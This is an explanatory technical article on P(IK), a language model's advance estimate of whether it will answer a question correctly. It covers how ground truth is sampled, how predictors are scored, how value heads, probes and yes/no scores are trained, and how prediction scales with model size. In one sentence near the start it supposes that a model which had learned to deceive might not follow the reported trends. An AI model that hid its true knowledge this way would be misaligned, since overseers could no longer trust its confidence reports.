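# Predicting whether a language model knows an answer before it answers: P(IK) and how it scales

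## What P(IK) measures and how predictions of it are scored

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a language model's estimate of the probability that it will answer a question correctly, computed from the question alone before the model writes any answer. For example, a model will correctly answer "Who was the first president of the United States?" nearly every time, because Washington's name appears throughout the text it learned from, so a good P(IK) for that question is close to 1. A good P(IK) is low for "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", because Idaho's rodeo hall of fame appears much less often in that text and the model may well have to guess.

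Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced P(IK) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their largest model's predictor returned 18% for the rodeo question. They wanted to eventually train honest AI systems, and they argued that a system has to recognise what it does and does not know before it can report its confidence faithfully. They use "honesty" to cover several things, including factual accuracy, truthful probabilities and the absence of deception, and P(IK) belongs to the part they call self-knowledge.

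Kadavath and colleagues also studied self-knowledge as a test case for generalisation. They wanted to see whether honest self-assessment carries over from easy questions to hard ones and from one subject to another, because AI systems may one day know things that people don't. They did not study deception, and they note that a model that had learned to deceive might not follow the simple trends they report.

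Kadavath and colleagues cite related earlier work. Mielke and colleagues (2020) worked on matching a chatbot's expressed confidence to its chance of being correct, and Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a model to express its uncertainty about arithmetic in words.

### Ground truth is a fraction

Checking a P(IK) prediction requires knowing how often the model answers the question correctly, which can't be determined from a single answer. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the program picks one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. At temperature 1, it picks a token at random using the model's probabilities unchanged, so the rodeo question can yield Idaho on one run and Wyoming on the next.

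Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, marked each one right or wrong, and called the fraction of right answers the ground-truth P(IK). Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) later took the same approach in *SCIURus*, a study of where uncertainty arises inside a network, running each question 32 times. Their predictor should return 0.47 for a question the model answers correctly 47% of the time.

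Ground-truth P(IK) is defined at a sampling temperature of 1. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to Idaho, the correct answer to the rodeo question, and spreads the rest over other states. Its ground truth is 0.6 at temperature 1, but would be 1 at temperature 0 because the model would answer Idaho every time. Ground-truth P(IK) therefore reflects the model's whole distribution of answers, including the ones it would rarely give.

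The fraction of correct answers in thirty draws is also a rough estimate. If a model gets a question right exactly half the time, the standard error is about 0.09, so measured fractions of 0.45 and 0.55 are hard to tell apart. The fraction also depends on how answers are marked. For trivia, Kadavath and colleagues compared strings of text, while Teplica and colleagues accepted any reply that contained a correct answer. A correct answer in unexpected wording can be marked wrong, which lowers the fraction even though the model's knowledge is the same.

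The fraction can also be too high. Owain Evans, a researcher on truthful AI, gave Kadavath and colleagues the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. (A composite number is a whole number above 1 that is not prime, such as 4 or 91.) Seventy-four of these integers are composite, so a model that picks at random will be right about three times in four and have an apparent P(IK) of roughly 0.75, even if it doesn't know what "composite" means.

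A blind guess at a US state is right one time in 50, so luck adds little to the model's chance of answering the rodeo question correctly. Luck adds a lot when many answers are acceptable or there are few choices. A predictor that returned 0.75 for the composite-number question would be exactly right. P(IK) predicts how likely the model is to answer correctly, and "know" describes this better for some questions than for others.

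P(IK) also does not measure how consistent a model's answers are. A model that names the same wrong state 30 times out of 30 has a ground truth of 0. Kadavath and colleagues tested the spread of answers as an alternative signal, estimating it from 200 samples per question. On trivia, a narrow spread was associated with correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the signal got worse as the models got larger. The larger models solved harder problems, but they often wrote many different correct programs, so a wide spread no longer indicated that a model couldn't solve the problem.

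### P(IK) and P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues also studied P(True), the probability a model assigns to a particular proposed answer being correct. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, offered "True" and "False" as lettered options, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "True".

One of the paper's sample prompts shows the difference between P(IK) and P(True). The question is who the third president of the United States was, and the prompt lists five answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. If those five were all the samples, the question as a whole would have a ground-truth P(IK) of 0.4, because two of the five give the correct answer, Jefferson. P(True) has a separate value for each answer, and should be near 1 for Jefferson and near 0 for Monroe.

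P(IK) is predicted before any answer exists, while P(True) requires an answer to evaluate. A system could therefore use a low P(IK) to decline a question or look something up before generating a reply. The more important difference is that P(True) concerns a fact about the world, such as whether Jefferson was the third president, so its ideal value for the answer "Jefferson" is the same for every model. P(IK) depends on whether a given model will answer "Jefferson", which can vary between models with different training. Kadavath and colleagues make the same distinction but caution that a predictor might only be learning how hard a question is in general, a possibility they tested using a second model.

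### The models and the tasks

The experiments used four language models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Kadavath and colleagues left out smaller models because small models did poorly on many of the tests. Each model trained on 850 billion tokens of text, about a tenth of it computer code. The P(IK) work used pure language models, which had learned only to continue text, without the further training that makes a chat assistant. The researchers then trained each model to predict its own record of right and wrong answers.

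Five kinds of task supplied the questions:

- TriviaQA: short factual questions, such as where the intercostal muscles are (between the ribs). Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, assembled 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts.
- LAMBADA: fill in the missing last word of a story passage. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, chose passages whose last word people can guess from the whole text but not from the final sentence alone.
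- Arithmetic: computer-generated calculations that run from 4 plus 9 up to the likes of 622 × 363 − 596.
- Python function synthesis: given the start of a real program file from GitHub, ending in a function's name and description, write the function so that it passes a test.
- GSM8K: school mathematics problems in words that take several steps, from the 8,500 that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released. The model writes out its reasoning, and only the final number counts.

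TriviaQA is the only one of these that tests knowledge in the everyday sense. For the others, "knowing" means being able to do the task, such as working out 622 × 363 − 596 or writing a Python function that runs. P(IK) treats recall and skill alike because it predicts only whether the answer will be marked correct.

### Three ways to score a predictor

A predictor returns a number between 0 and 1 for each question, and the ground truth is also a number between 0 and 1. The usual scores compare a prediction with a yes or no, so Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right, and as not known otherwise. They sometimes lowered this threshold to a quarter on GSM8K because so few problems met it.

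AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. It depends only on the order of the predictions. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If predictions are well calibrated, about 70% of those near 0.7 come true. To draw a calibration chart, Kadavath and colleagues sort the predictions into groups of equal size and compare the average prediction in each group with the share that came true. The expected calibration error is the average gap over ten such groups.

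The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome,

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the prediction for question i, and cᵢ is 1 if the outcome was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Ranking and calibration both affect it. A predictor that always returns 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a handy mark to compare against.

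To see how these scores behave, suppose a predictor returns 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 for four questions, and the model then gets them right, wrong, right and wrong. The table also includes the same predictions with each one halved.

| Outcome | Prediction | Squared error | Halved prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.3025 |
| wrong | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
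| right | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| wrong | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| mean (Brier score) | | 0.185 | | 0.259 |

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one correctly answered and one incorrectly answered question in which the correctly answered question has the higher prediction. There are four such pairs here. The 0.9 is higher than both 0.6 and 0.1, and the 0.4 is higher than 0.1 but lower than 0.6. Three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.75. Halving every prediction doesn't change the order, so AUROC stays the same.

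Halving the predictions raises the Brier score from 0.185 to about 0.259, because they now average 0.25 even though half of the answers were right. A predictor that returns 0.5 for every question does slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.25. It is also well calibrated on these four questions, since its average matches the success rate exactly, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it cannot identify which questions are worth declining.

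Which fault is worse depends on how the predictions are used. Sending the tenth of questions with the lowest predictions to a human expert requires only a good ranking, so the halved predictions would work as well as the originals. The predictions must also be calibrated if the system shows users "70% likely to be right" or declines every question with a prediction below 0.5. With the halved predictions, that cut-off would make the system decline all four questions, including the two it gets right.

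Bad calibration is also easier to fix than a poor AUROC. Doubling the halved predictions restores them completely, and in practice a few graded questions of the new kind may be enough to find a suitable correction. A correction that keeps the predictions in the same order cannot improve AUROC.

Real signals can also differ in how well they rank answers and how well they are calibrated. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) put 7,227 TriviaQA questions to Gemma 3 27B and compared two measures of the model's confidence in the answers it had just given. The probabilities of the answer's tokens ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the model's stated confidence did (AUROC of 0.76 against 0.74), but they were worse calibrated (expected calibration error of 0.20 against 0.13). Both measures are closer to P(True) than to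 P(IK) because they concern an answer already given, but P(IK) is scored the same way.

Brier scores can be misleading when a task is very hard. If a model gets only 5% of problems right, a predictor that always returns 0.05 has a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks very good, but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Kadavath and colleagues warn that their Brier scores on GSM8K are somewhat misleading for this reason, since the model gets most of the problems wrong and the predictions for those problems are low.

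The cut at one half can also penalize accurate predictions. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the question counts as known, so the outcome is 1. A prediction of exactly 0.6 then has a squared error of 0.16, while an overconfident prediction of 1.0 has none. A predictor that matched the ground-truth fraction on every question could therefore still have a Brier score well above zero. The cut also falls where the measurement is least reliable. Questions with 14 and 16 right answers out of 30 get different labels, even though the difference is well within sampling noise. A Brier score from the 2022 paper is therefore more useful for comparison with another score for the same model and task than for judging how far the predictions are from the true fractions.

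## How a P(IK) predictor is trained

Kadavath and colleagues trained a language model further to predict P(IK), using the marked answers that give its ground-truth P(IK) as training data. Other researchers have since built predictors that leave the language model unchanged, including some that don't use its internals. Nearly all of these predictors need questions, the model's answers, and a way to mark those answers.

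### The 2022 recipe

Kadavath and colleagues first trained on TriviaQA alone because it has a large training set. In the prompt, they put ten other randomly chosen TriviaQA questions and their answers before each question. These examples make a model almost always reply with a short answer too, which matters because replies are graded by comparing strings. When the researchers added LAMBADA and arithmetic to the training data, they used ten examples for those as well. They gave none for the Python problems, where the prompt already contains the start of a file.

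Each of the model's 30 marked answers to a question then becomes one training example. The example contains the prompt, the question and a label, either "I know" or "I don't know", but not the answer itself. If a model correctly locates the intercostal muscles 20 times out of 30, the training set gets 20 copies of that question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

The predictor is a value head. A language model computes a long list of activations at every token and normally turns them into probabilities for the next token. The value head is a separate output layer that turns activations into a single number z, the logit, and the sigmoid function σ converts this into a probability:

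p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. The head produces a number at every token, but Kadavath and colleagues trained and tested it only at the last token, when the model has read the whole question.

A new head's outputs are meaningless until it is trained, and worked examples in the prompt can't train it. Kadavath and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the head together with every parameter of the language model. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was one third of the pretraining rate. Each adjustment was averaged over a batch of 7,680 training examples.

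They also tried a version without a value head. They trained the model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" as text, with a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They hoped that a few worked examples in the prompt would then adapt the predictor to new kinds of question, which an untrained head can't do. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the value head, which also makes it easy to read P(IK) at any point in a text. They still thought the verbal version was worth another look, and these early results are weak evidence against it.

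### Why 30 hard labels act as one soft label

It may seem odd to train on 30 copies of a question whose labels contradict each other. The copies are a convenient way to teach the model a fraction. Cross-entropy, the loss that training tries to reduce, is −ln p for a copy labelled "I know" and −ln(1 − p) for a copy labelled "I don't know". If k of n answers were right, the average loss over all n copies is

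L(p) = −(k/n) ln p − (1 − k/n) ln(1 − p).

This is exactly the loss for a single example with the soft label k/n. To find the best prediction, set the derivative to zero:

dL/dp = −(k/n)/p + (1 − k/n)/(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = k/n.

The second derivative is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is the only minimum. With 20 right answers out of 30, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 2/3, where it equals about 0.637. It rises to 0.693 at a prediction of 0.5, to 0.838 at 0.9 and to 1.542 at 0.99. The overconfident prediction of 0.99 has a high loss because each of the ten "I don't know" copies has a loss of −ln(0.01), or about 4.6.

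Looking at the logit gives the same result. Each "I know" copy pushes the logit up in proportion to 1 − p, and each "I don't know" copy pushes it down in proportion to p. These pushes balance when 20(1 − p) = 10p, so p = 2/3.

With 30 answers, the label still has a sampling error of about 0.09. If a question's true success rate is 2/3, its label could easily be 17/30 (0.57) or 23/30 (0.77). Labels are as likely to be too high as too low, so the errors tend to cancel when training averages over many examples.

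A large batch reduces the effect of noise in the labels. Each copy of a question has a label of 0 or 1, and for a question with a success rate of 2/3, these labels have a standard deviation of about 0.47. If every question in a batch had that success rate and the copies were independent draws, the standard deviation of the average label would be about 0.03 for a batch of 256 and about 0.005 for a batch of 7,680. Kadavath and colleagues report that a larger batch than normal was important for learning, which they attribute to their noisy labels.

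Sampling also takes a large share of the compute. A training set of 10,000 questions requires 300,000 answers, and a program must mark each one. Training could work with fewer answers per question, since even one answer at temperature 1 gives a label that is right on average. But the labels would be much noisier, so the predictor would need more questions to compensate.

### Probes that leave the model unchanged

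A probe takes a frozen model's activations as input, so training it involves far fewer parameters than fine-tuning does. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained one to predict how well a model would answer questions about a person, place or other entity, given only its name. They fed the model a phrase such as "This document describes Napoleon" and averaged the activations at the end of the name over three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the network. The result is a vector z, and the prediction is

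f(z) = σ(θ · z),

where θ contains one learned weight for each entry of z. The label is the fraction of questions about the entity that the model answered correctly, so it is a soft label from the start. For George Washington and the model Pythia 12B, for example, it was 0.67 over 12 questions. Gottesman and Geva minimised the squared error, which also has its minimum at the average outcome. When they left out the sigmoid, the predictions bunched in a narrow range around 0.5.

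The study used 3,472 entities with an average of 5.3 questions each. Across six models, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy, compared with at most 0.32 for the number of visits to the entity's Wikipedia page. The probe is coarser than P(IK) because it gives each entity a single score, so it can't distinguish an easy question about Napoleon from a hard one.

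Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, made a prediction for each request instead. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B and covered 15 kinds of task, including translation and summarisation. Their predictor takes the activations x at the last token of the request and computes

H = down(up(x) × SiLU(gate(x))).

Here "up", "gate" and "down" are learned linear layers, and SiLU is a smooth function that largely suppresses negative inputs. The gate controls how much of each component of up(x) gets through, so the predictor can detect patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

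Long replies have no single correct string to compare with, so Ji and colleagues combined three automatic measures of quality and faithfulness. They labelled a reply 1 if it passed all three and 0 if it failed all three. They reported an average accuracy of 84%, but this rule doesn't cover replies on which the measures disagree. Those are probably the borderline cases, so 84% may be an overestimate.

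### The difference-of-means probe

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler probe to test whether a single direction in a model's activations separates the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong. A more flexible predictor could have succeeded even if no such direction existed.

They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, let the model answer once at temperature 0, and marked the answer. They then averaged the activations for all the questions the model got right (μ_true) and for all those it got wrong (μ_false). The direction is the difference between the two averages, w = μ_true − μ_false, and the midpoint is μ = ½(μ_true + μ_false). A new question with activations h gets the score

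score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score is the distance from the midpoint along the line that joins the two averages. It is positive on the "right" side and negative on the "wrong" side.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose μ_true is (4, 1) and μ_false is (0, −2). Then w is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2, −0.5). A question with activations (4, 0) scores (2 × 4 + 0.5 × 3)/5 = 1.9, and one with activations (1, −1) scores −1.1. The first question ranks higher, but 1.9 is a distance and doesn't correspond to any particular chance of success.

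The label also differs from the one used in 2022, because it comes from a single answer at temperature 0 and is therefore either right or wrong rather than a fraction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using several samples in future work.

Their probe needs very little data. They trained it on TriviaQA sets of different sizes, averaging ten runs at each size. It performed robustly with 160 examples, and with 2,560 it matched the result from the full set of 48,540. Larger models needed fewer examples. The probe probably needs so little data because it only has to estimate two averages. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so going from 160 to 2,560 cuts the error by a factor of four, and after that the probe's direction changes little.

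The figure of 160 excludes another 10,000 TriviaQA questions that the researchers first used to choose a layer. Someone starting with a new model would also need marked examples to make this choice, though perhaps fewer. More data also doesn't help when the direction is wrong. On GSM8K, the trivia-trained probe stayed near chance at every training size.

A probe can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. In the programming tasks of *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted success better than chance, so a probe might have been measuring only length. The paper therefore subtracted from each activation the part that a linear function of prompt length could predict, then trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid) on the rest.

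### Asking the model yes or no

Another way to get a prediction is to ask the model whether it can answer. A bare yes or no is not very useful. When Ji and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B, it replied "yes" to 99% of the requests it could handle, but it was also overconfident about those it couldn't. The probability the model assigns to "yes" is more informative, because it can differ widely between two questions that both get a "yes".

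Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked "Can you answer this question correctly?" and computed

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Dividing by the sum removes the probability the model gives to every other token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" has 0.1, J is 0.75, even though the model would most likely have started its reply with another token.

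J requires no training, but the untrained version does not predict very well. On 1,000 held-out TriviaQA questions, it had an AUROC of 0.69 for Qwen2.5-7B. J was above 0.5 for 68% of the questions the model then got wrong, so it is not a calibrated probability.

Fu and colleagues therefore trained it. The loss is −ln J if the model's answer was right and −ln(1 − J) if it was wrong, the same cross-entropy as in 2022 but with a single label per question. They used 5,000 TriviaQA questions, and a larger language model judged whether each answer matched the accepted one in meaning. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies the model's existing layers, rather than adjusting the whole model. In their main method, they repeated the labelling at several stages while the model was learning new facts, so that the labels reflected what it could answer at each stage.

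The training doesn't always work. In a supplementary experiment, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 remained at an AUROC of 0.500 after training on yes/no judgments. Fu and colleagues conclude that right/wrong labels are not always enough to produce a useful signal. However, Ji and colleagues and Gottesman and Geva got useful predictions from Llama 2's activations. The tasks and labels differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model had relevant information that the yes/no training didn't bring out.

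Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tried to improve the yes/no score without any training. Their starting point is a softmax over the "yes" and "no" logits, which is algebraically the same as J. They compute it at every layer l and at every token n of the prompt, not only at the end, and take a weighted average:

IC = Σₙ Σₗ wₙ⁽ˡ⁾ P(Yes | hₙ⁽ˡ⁾).

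The weights are largest at the last token of the last layer and decrease with distance from it. Centring them on another position would sometimes be better. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a different position was the most informative, but finding it requires marked examples, which Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid using.

Asking the model to state a percentage needs even less access to it, since the reply is the prediction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tried this on six models without training them for it. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.64, compared with 0.73 to 0.83 for their probe. Kadavath and colleagues had trained their model to state percentages before dropping that approach, so these results don't settle whether they were right to drop it.

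### Assessors, which use only the question's text

An assessor is a classifier that predicts a model's success without using anything from inside the model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built theirs from an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a question into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. With e for this list, the simpler of their two assessors computes

p = σ(b + v · e),

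where the weights v and the constant b come from logistic regression. The other assessor uses boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of if-then rules and can represent more complicated patterns. Both learn from the language model's marked answers, so each model gets its own assessor even though the inputs are the same for all of them.

Assessors do well on familiar kinds of question. On held-out TriviaQA questions, the logistic regression had a higher AUROC than the difference-of-means probe for five of the six models, and the boosted trees had a higher one for all six. With Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.85 for logistic regression, 0.90 for the trees and 0.80 for the probe. The probe usually did better on other kinds of factual question.

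The comparison on TriviaQA was uneven. The probe is a plain difference between two averages, while the assessors fit their weights or rules to the labels, so some of their lead may come from a better classifier rather than better input. A fairer test would train the same classifier on both inputs. Still, a high score on familiar trivia isn't enough to show that a predictor uses what the particular model knows. An assessor can learn that questions about obscure medieval bishops are usually hard with no information about the model except whether it answered past questions correctly.

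How well an assessor can predict success from question text alone depends on the questions. *HARISSA* (2026) describes a classifier trained this way that had an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on the medical questions of MedQA. According to the paper, the wording of a BBH problem shows how difficult it is, whereas success on a medical question depends on whether the model knows the fact.

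### What each design requires and returns

| Predictor | Access needed | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value head, 2022 recipe | all the weights | whole model and head, 30 answers per question | probability |
| Difference-of-means probe | activations at one layer | two averages, one answer per question | ranking score |
| Yes/no score J, trained | weights for training, token probabilities in use | small adapter, one answer per question and training stage | number from 0 to 1, trained as a probability |
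| Yes/no score averaged over layers | activations at all layers | none | number from 0 to 1, best treated as a ranking |
| Assessor (logistic regression) | question text and past marks | classifier on embeddings | probability |
| Percentage in words, untrained | the model's replies | none | stated percentage |

The choice of method often depends on access to the model. If a company offers its model only through a chat window, outsiders can't see the weights or activations, so they can use only an assessor or a stated percentage. They can also use the yes/no score if the service returns token probabilities.

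For trained predictors, running the language model to get answers and activations usually takes most of the computing time. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about 60 hours on NVIDIA A100 processors for their larger models and about 100 hours on the slower A40 for the smaller ones, mostly to collect activations. Training the probe on 10,000 stored examples took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

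Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation, because it uses activations the model already produces when reading the question. Ji and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds for their prediction, compared with 3.37 seconds to generate a reply of up to 50 tokens. A yes/no score needs a short additional prompt. An assessor needs a call to an embedding model, but it can predict before the language model runs, which is convenient for choosing between several models.

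Fine-tuning can change the model's answers. The 2022 labels describe the model before fine-tuning, so anyone who wants both the original answers and the predictions has to keep two versions of it. Fu and colleagues measured how training seven models on yes/no judgments affected their accuracy on the questions themselves. Accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to three percentage points in six models, but fell by 14 points in the smallest, which has half a billion parameters. Training a probe on a frozen model leaves the model's answers unchanged.

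The value head and the logistic-regression assessor output probabilities because cross-entropy loss is lowest when their outputs match the true fraction of correct answers. This holds only for questions like those in the training set. The difference-of-means score must be converted to a probability, for example by fitting a curve p = σ(a × score + c) to some labeled examples.

Those marked examples should come from the kind of question the predictor will face. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a predictor on trivia questions and used the same data to choose a cut-off for turning its scores into yes/no predictions. For Ministral 8B on questions about which country a city is in, the scores ranked the questions well (AUROC 0.84), but only 50% of the predictions were right because the cut-off was wrong for these questions.

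## How prediction changes with model size

Each of the four models that Kadavath and colleagues studied in 2022 learned to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, and the larger models generally predicted better. Later studies found that the effect of size depends on the kind of predictor, ranging from very small to large. The trend in the 2022 study also has several possible explanations.

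### From 800 million to 52 billion parameters

On held-out TriviaQA questions, the smallest predictors had the highest calibration error, and the larger ones were very well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues plot calibration curves for the full range of sizes but give numerical scores only for the 52-billion-parameter predictor, which had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151.

Well before 52 billion parameters, models may stop getting better at ranking trivia questions by how likely they are to answer them correctly. For a separate experiment, Kadavath and colleagues pretrained two 12-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text. When these models predicted their own TriviaQA results, their AUROCs (0.863 and 0.872) and Brier scores (0.149 and 0.144) were about as good as those of a model four times their size. The comparison is rough because the pretraining text differed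 and each model answered a different set of questions correctly. Still, if size had a large effect on prediction for familiar questions, it would probably have shown up in these scores.

Size made a clearer difference on unfamiliar tasks. Kadavath and colleagues took predictors trained only on TriviaQA and tested them on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python function synthesis. AUROC generally rose with size on all three, and they concluded that larger predictors generalise better. The largest predictor, with 52 billion parameters, reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on Python and 0.606 on LAMBADA. The paper plots the results for smaller sizes without printing their values, so the direction of the trend is better supported than its steepness.

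Calibration on the unfamiliar tasks also tended to improve with size, but it was often poor even for the largest model. Kadavath and colleagues tested only the largest model on GSM8K because the problems were so hard, so those results can't show an effect of size. They describe their observations about capability trends as limited in power and scope, which seems right for four models from one family.

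Other measures in the same paper also improved with model size. On BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, larger models assigned better-calibrated probabilities to lettered answer options. P(True) also improved by most measures. Keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy, and raised it more for larger models. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to check answers improves faster with size than the ability to produce them.

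Brier scores can hide such a trend on HumanEval and GSM8K because the small models could score well by predicting failure every time. A larger model that solves some of the problems can score worse even if its predictions are much more useful.

### Two signals that need no training

Kadavath and colleagues also tested signals that a language model produces without P(IK) training. The two main signals require the model to write answers first, so they can't replace P(IK), but they show whether a larger model's ordinary outputs reveal more about what it knows.

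The simplest signal is the loss of a sampled answer. The model writes one answer at temperature 0, and the loss is the average surprise per token,

ℓ = −(1/m) Σ ln P(aₜ | question, earlier tokens),

where m is the number of tokens in the answer and aₜ is the token at position t. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a loss of about 0.34. Kadavath and colleagues averaged over tokens because a sum would grow with the length of the answer, and harder programming problems tend to need longer programs. On TriviaQA, right answers usually had a lower loss than wrong ones. On HumanEval, the model did poorly on all the problems where its answer had a high loss.

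The other signal is how much a model's answers to the same question vary. Kadavath and colleagues measured this variation as entropy, the average of −ln P(answer | question) over the sampled answers. The signal works on trivia, but on HumanEval it gets worse as models get larger, because larger models write many different correct programs.

Splitting the entropy into parts shows how varied correct programs weaken the signal. Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is right. Marking depends only on the answer, so the entropy is exactly

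H = h(p) + p × H_right + (1 − p) × H_wrong.

Here H_right is the entropy among the right answers, H_wrong is the entropy among the wrong ones, and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right.

A trivia question usually has one right answer, so H_right is close to zero. Suppose there are also 20 equally likely wrong answers, which gives an H_wrong of ln 20, or about 3.0. Entropy then separates the questions the model knows from the others:

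| Question | p | H_right | H_wrong | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trivia, known | 0.9 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.62 |
| trivia, mostly unknown | 0.1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.02 |
| program, known | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.32 |
| program, mostly unknown | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.32 |

For the programming problems in the table, the model can write 20 different correct programs, and the entropy is the same whether it succeeds 90% or 10% of the time. A small model that knows only one way to write a function would have entropies more like those in the trivia rows. As models grow and H_right increases, the entropy difference between known and unknown problems shrinks, and it can reverse if the correct programs are more varied than the wrong ones.

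Program length could also play a part, because this entropy adds up surprise over all the tokens in an answer. But length can't be the whole explanation, because another measure of diversity, which averages over tokens, also got worse with model size on HumanEval. For this measure, Kadavath and colleagues put 30 sampled answers into one prompt and computed the average loss per token. The loss is low if the answers resemble each other, because the later ones are then easy to predict.

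The definition of a known problem probably weakens the entropy signal too. For this test, a HumanEval problem counted as known if the model had a better than even chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this requires only 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ > 0.5, or p above about 0.067. A problem could therefore count as known when 93% of the model's programs were wrong, and there is no reason to expect low entropy then. The same definition applies to models of every size, so it doesn't explain the decline by itself.

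Grouping answers by meaning before computing the entropy would help with trivia, where "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer. For programs, it would require a way to tell whether two pieces of code do the same thing. A trained P(IK) predictor avoids this problem because it learns from whether each answer was marked correct, so 20 different working solutions all count equally.

### Size before and after judgment training

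J. Fu and colleagues made the most detailed size comparison since 2022. They measured the yes/no score in six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, before and after training the models to judge whether they could answer trivia questions. The table adds the gains they reported to the starting values to get the scores after training. It also includes the trained models from a second run with a separate set-up, which marked answers by exact match.

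| Parameters | Answers right before training | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | AUROC, trained, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20% | 0.519 | 0.732 | 0.801 |
| 1.5 billion | 35% | 0.529 | 0.784 | 0.824 |
| 3 billion | 39% | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.830 |
| 7 billion | 53% | 0.724 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| 14 billion | 66% | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.850 |
| 32 billion | 68% | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.844 |

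Without training, the largest model's AUROC is 0.30 higher than the smallest model's. After training, the difference is about 0.10, and only 0.04 in the second run, where the 7-billion-parameter model scores slightly higher than the two larger ones. Some of the remaining differences, such as that between 0.792 and 0.812, may be due to chance, because an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.014 when there are 1,000 test questions and about half are answered correctly.

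The untrained scores don't rise smoothly either. They are close to chance at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, jump by 0.21 at 3 billion, and then rise by only 0.08 over the next tenfold increase in size. One possible reason is that the two smallest models can't usefully answer a question about their own ability. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had a J above 0.5 for 28% of the questions it got wrong but only 15% of those it got right. A little training raised its AUROC to at least 0.73, so it could evidently learn to predict, to some extent, which questions it would get right, whether through self-knowledge or a general sense of difficulty.

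The smallest model's result needs some caution, because the model lost 14 points of accuracy and was left with only 6% of its answers right. Fu and colleagues compare each model's judgments with its own answers, so the trained AUROC of 0.732 describes a model that correctly answers fewer than a third as many questions as the original. If there were 1,000 test questions, only about 60 answers would be right, and the standard error would be closer to 0.04. After training, J was above 0.5 for essentially none of the questions, which is reasonable for a model that is nearly always wrong, and the score could still rank the questions.

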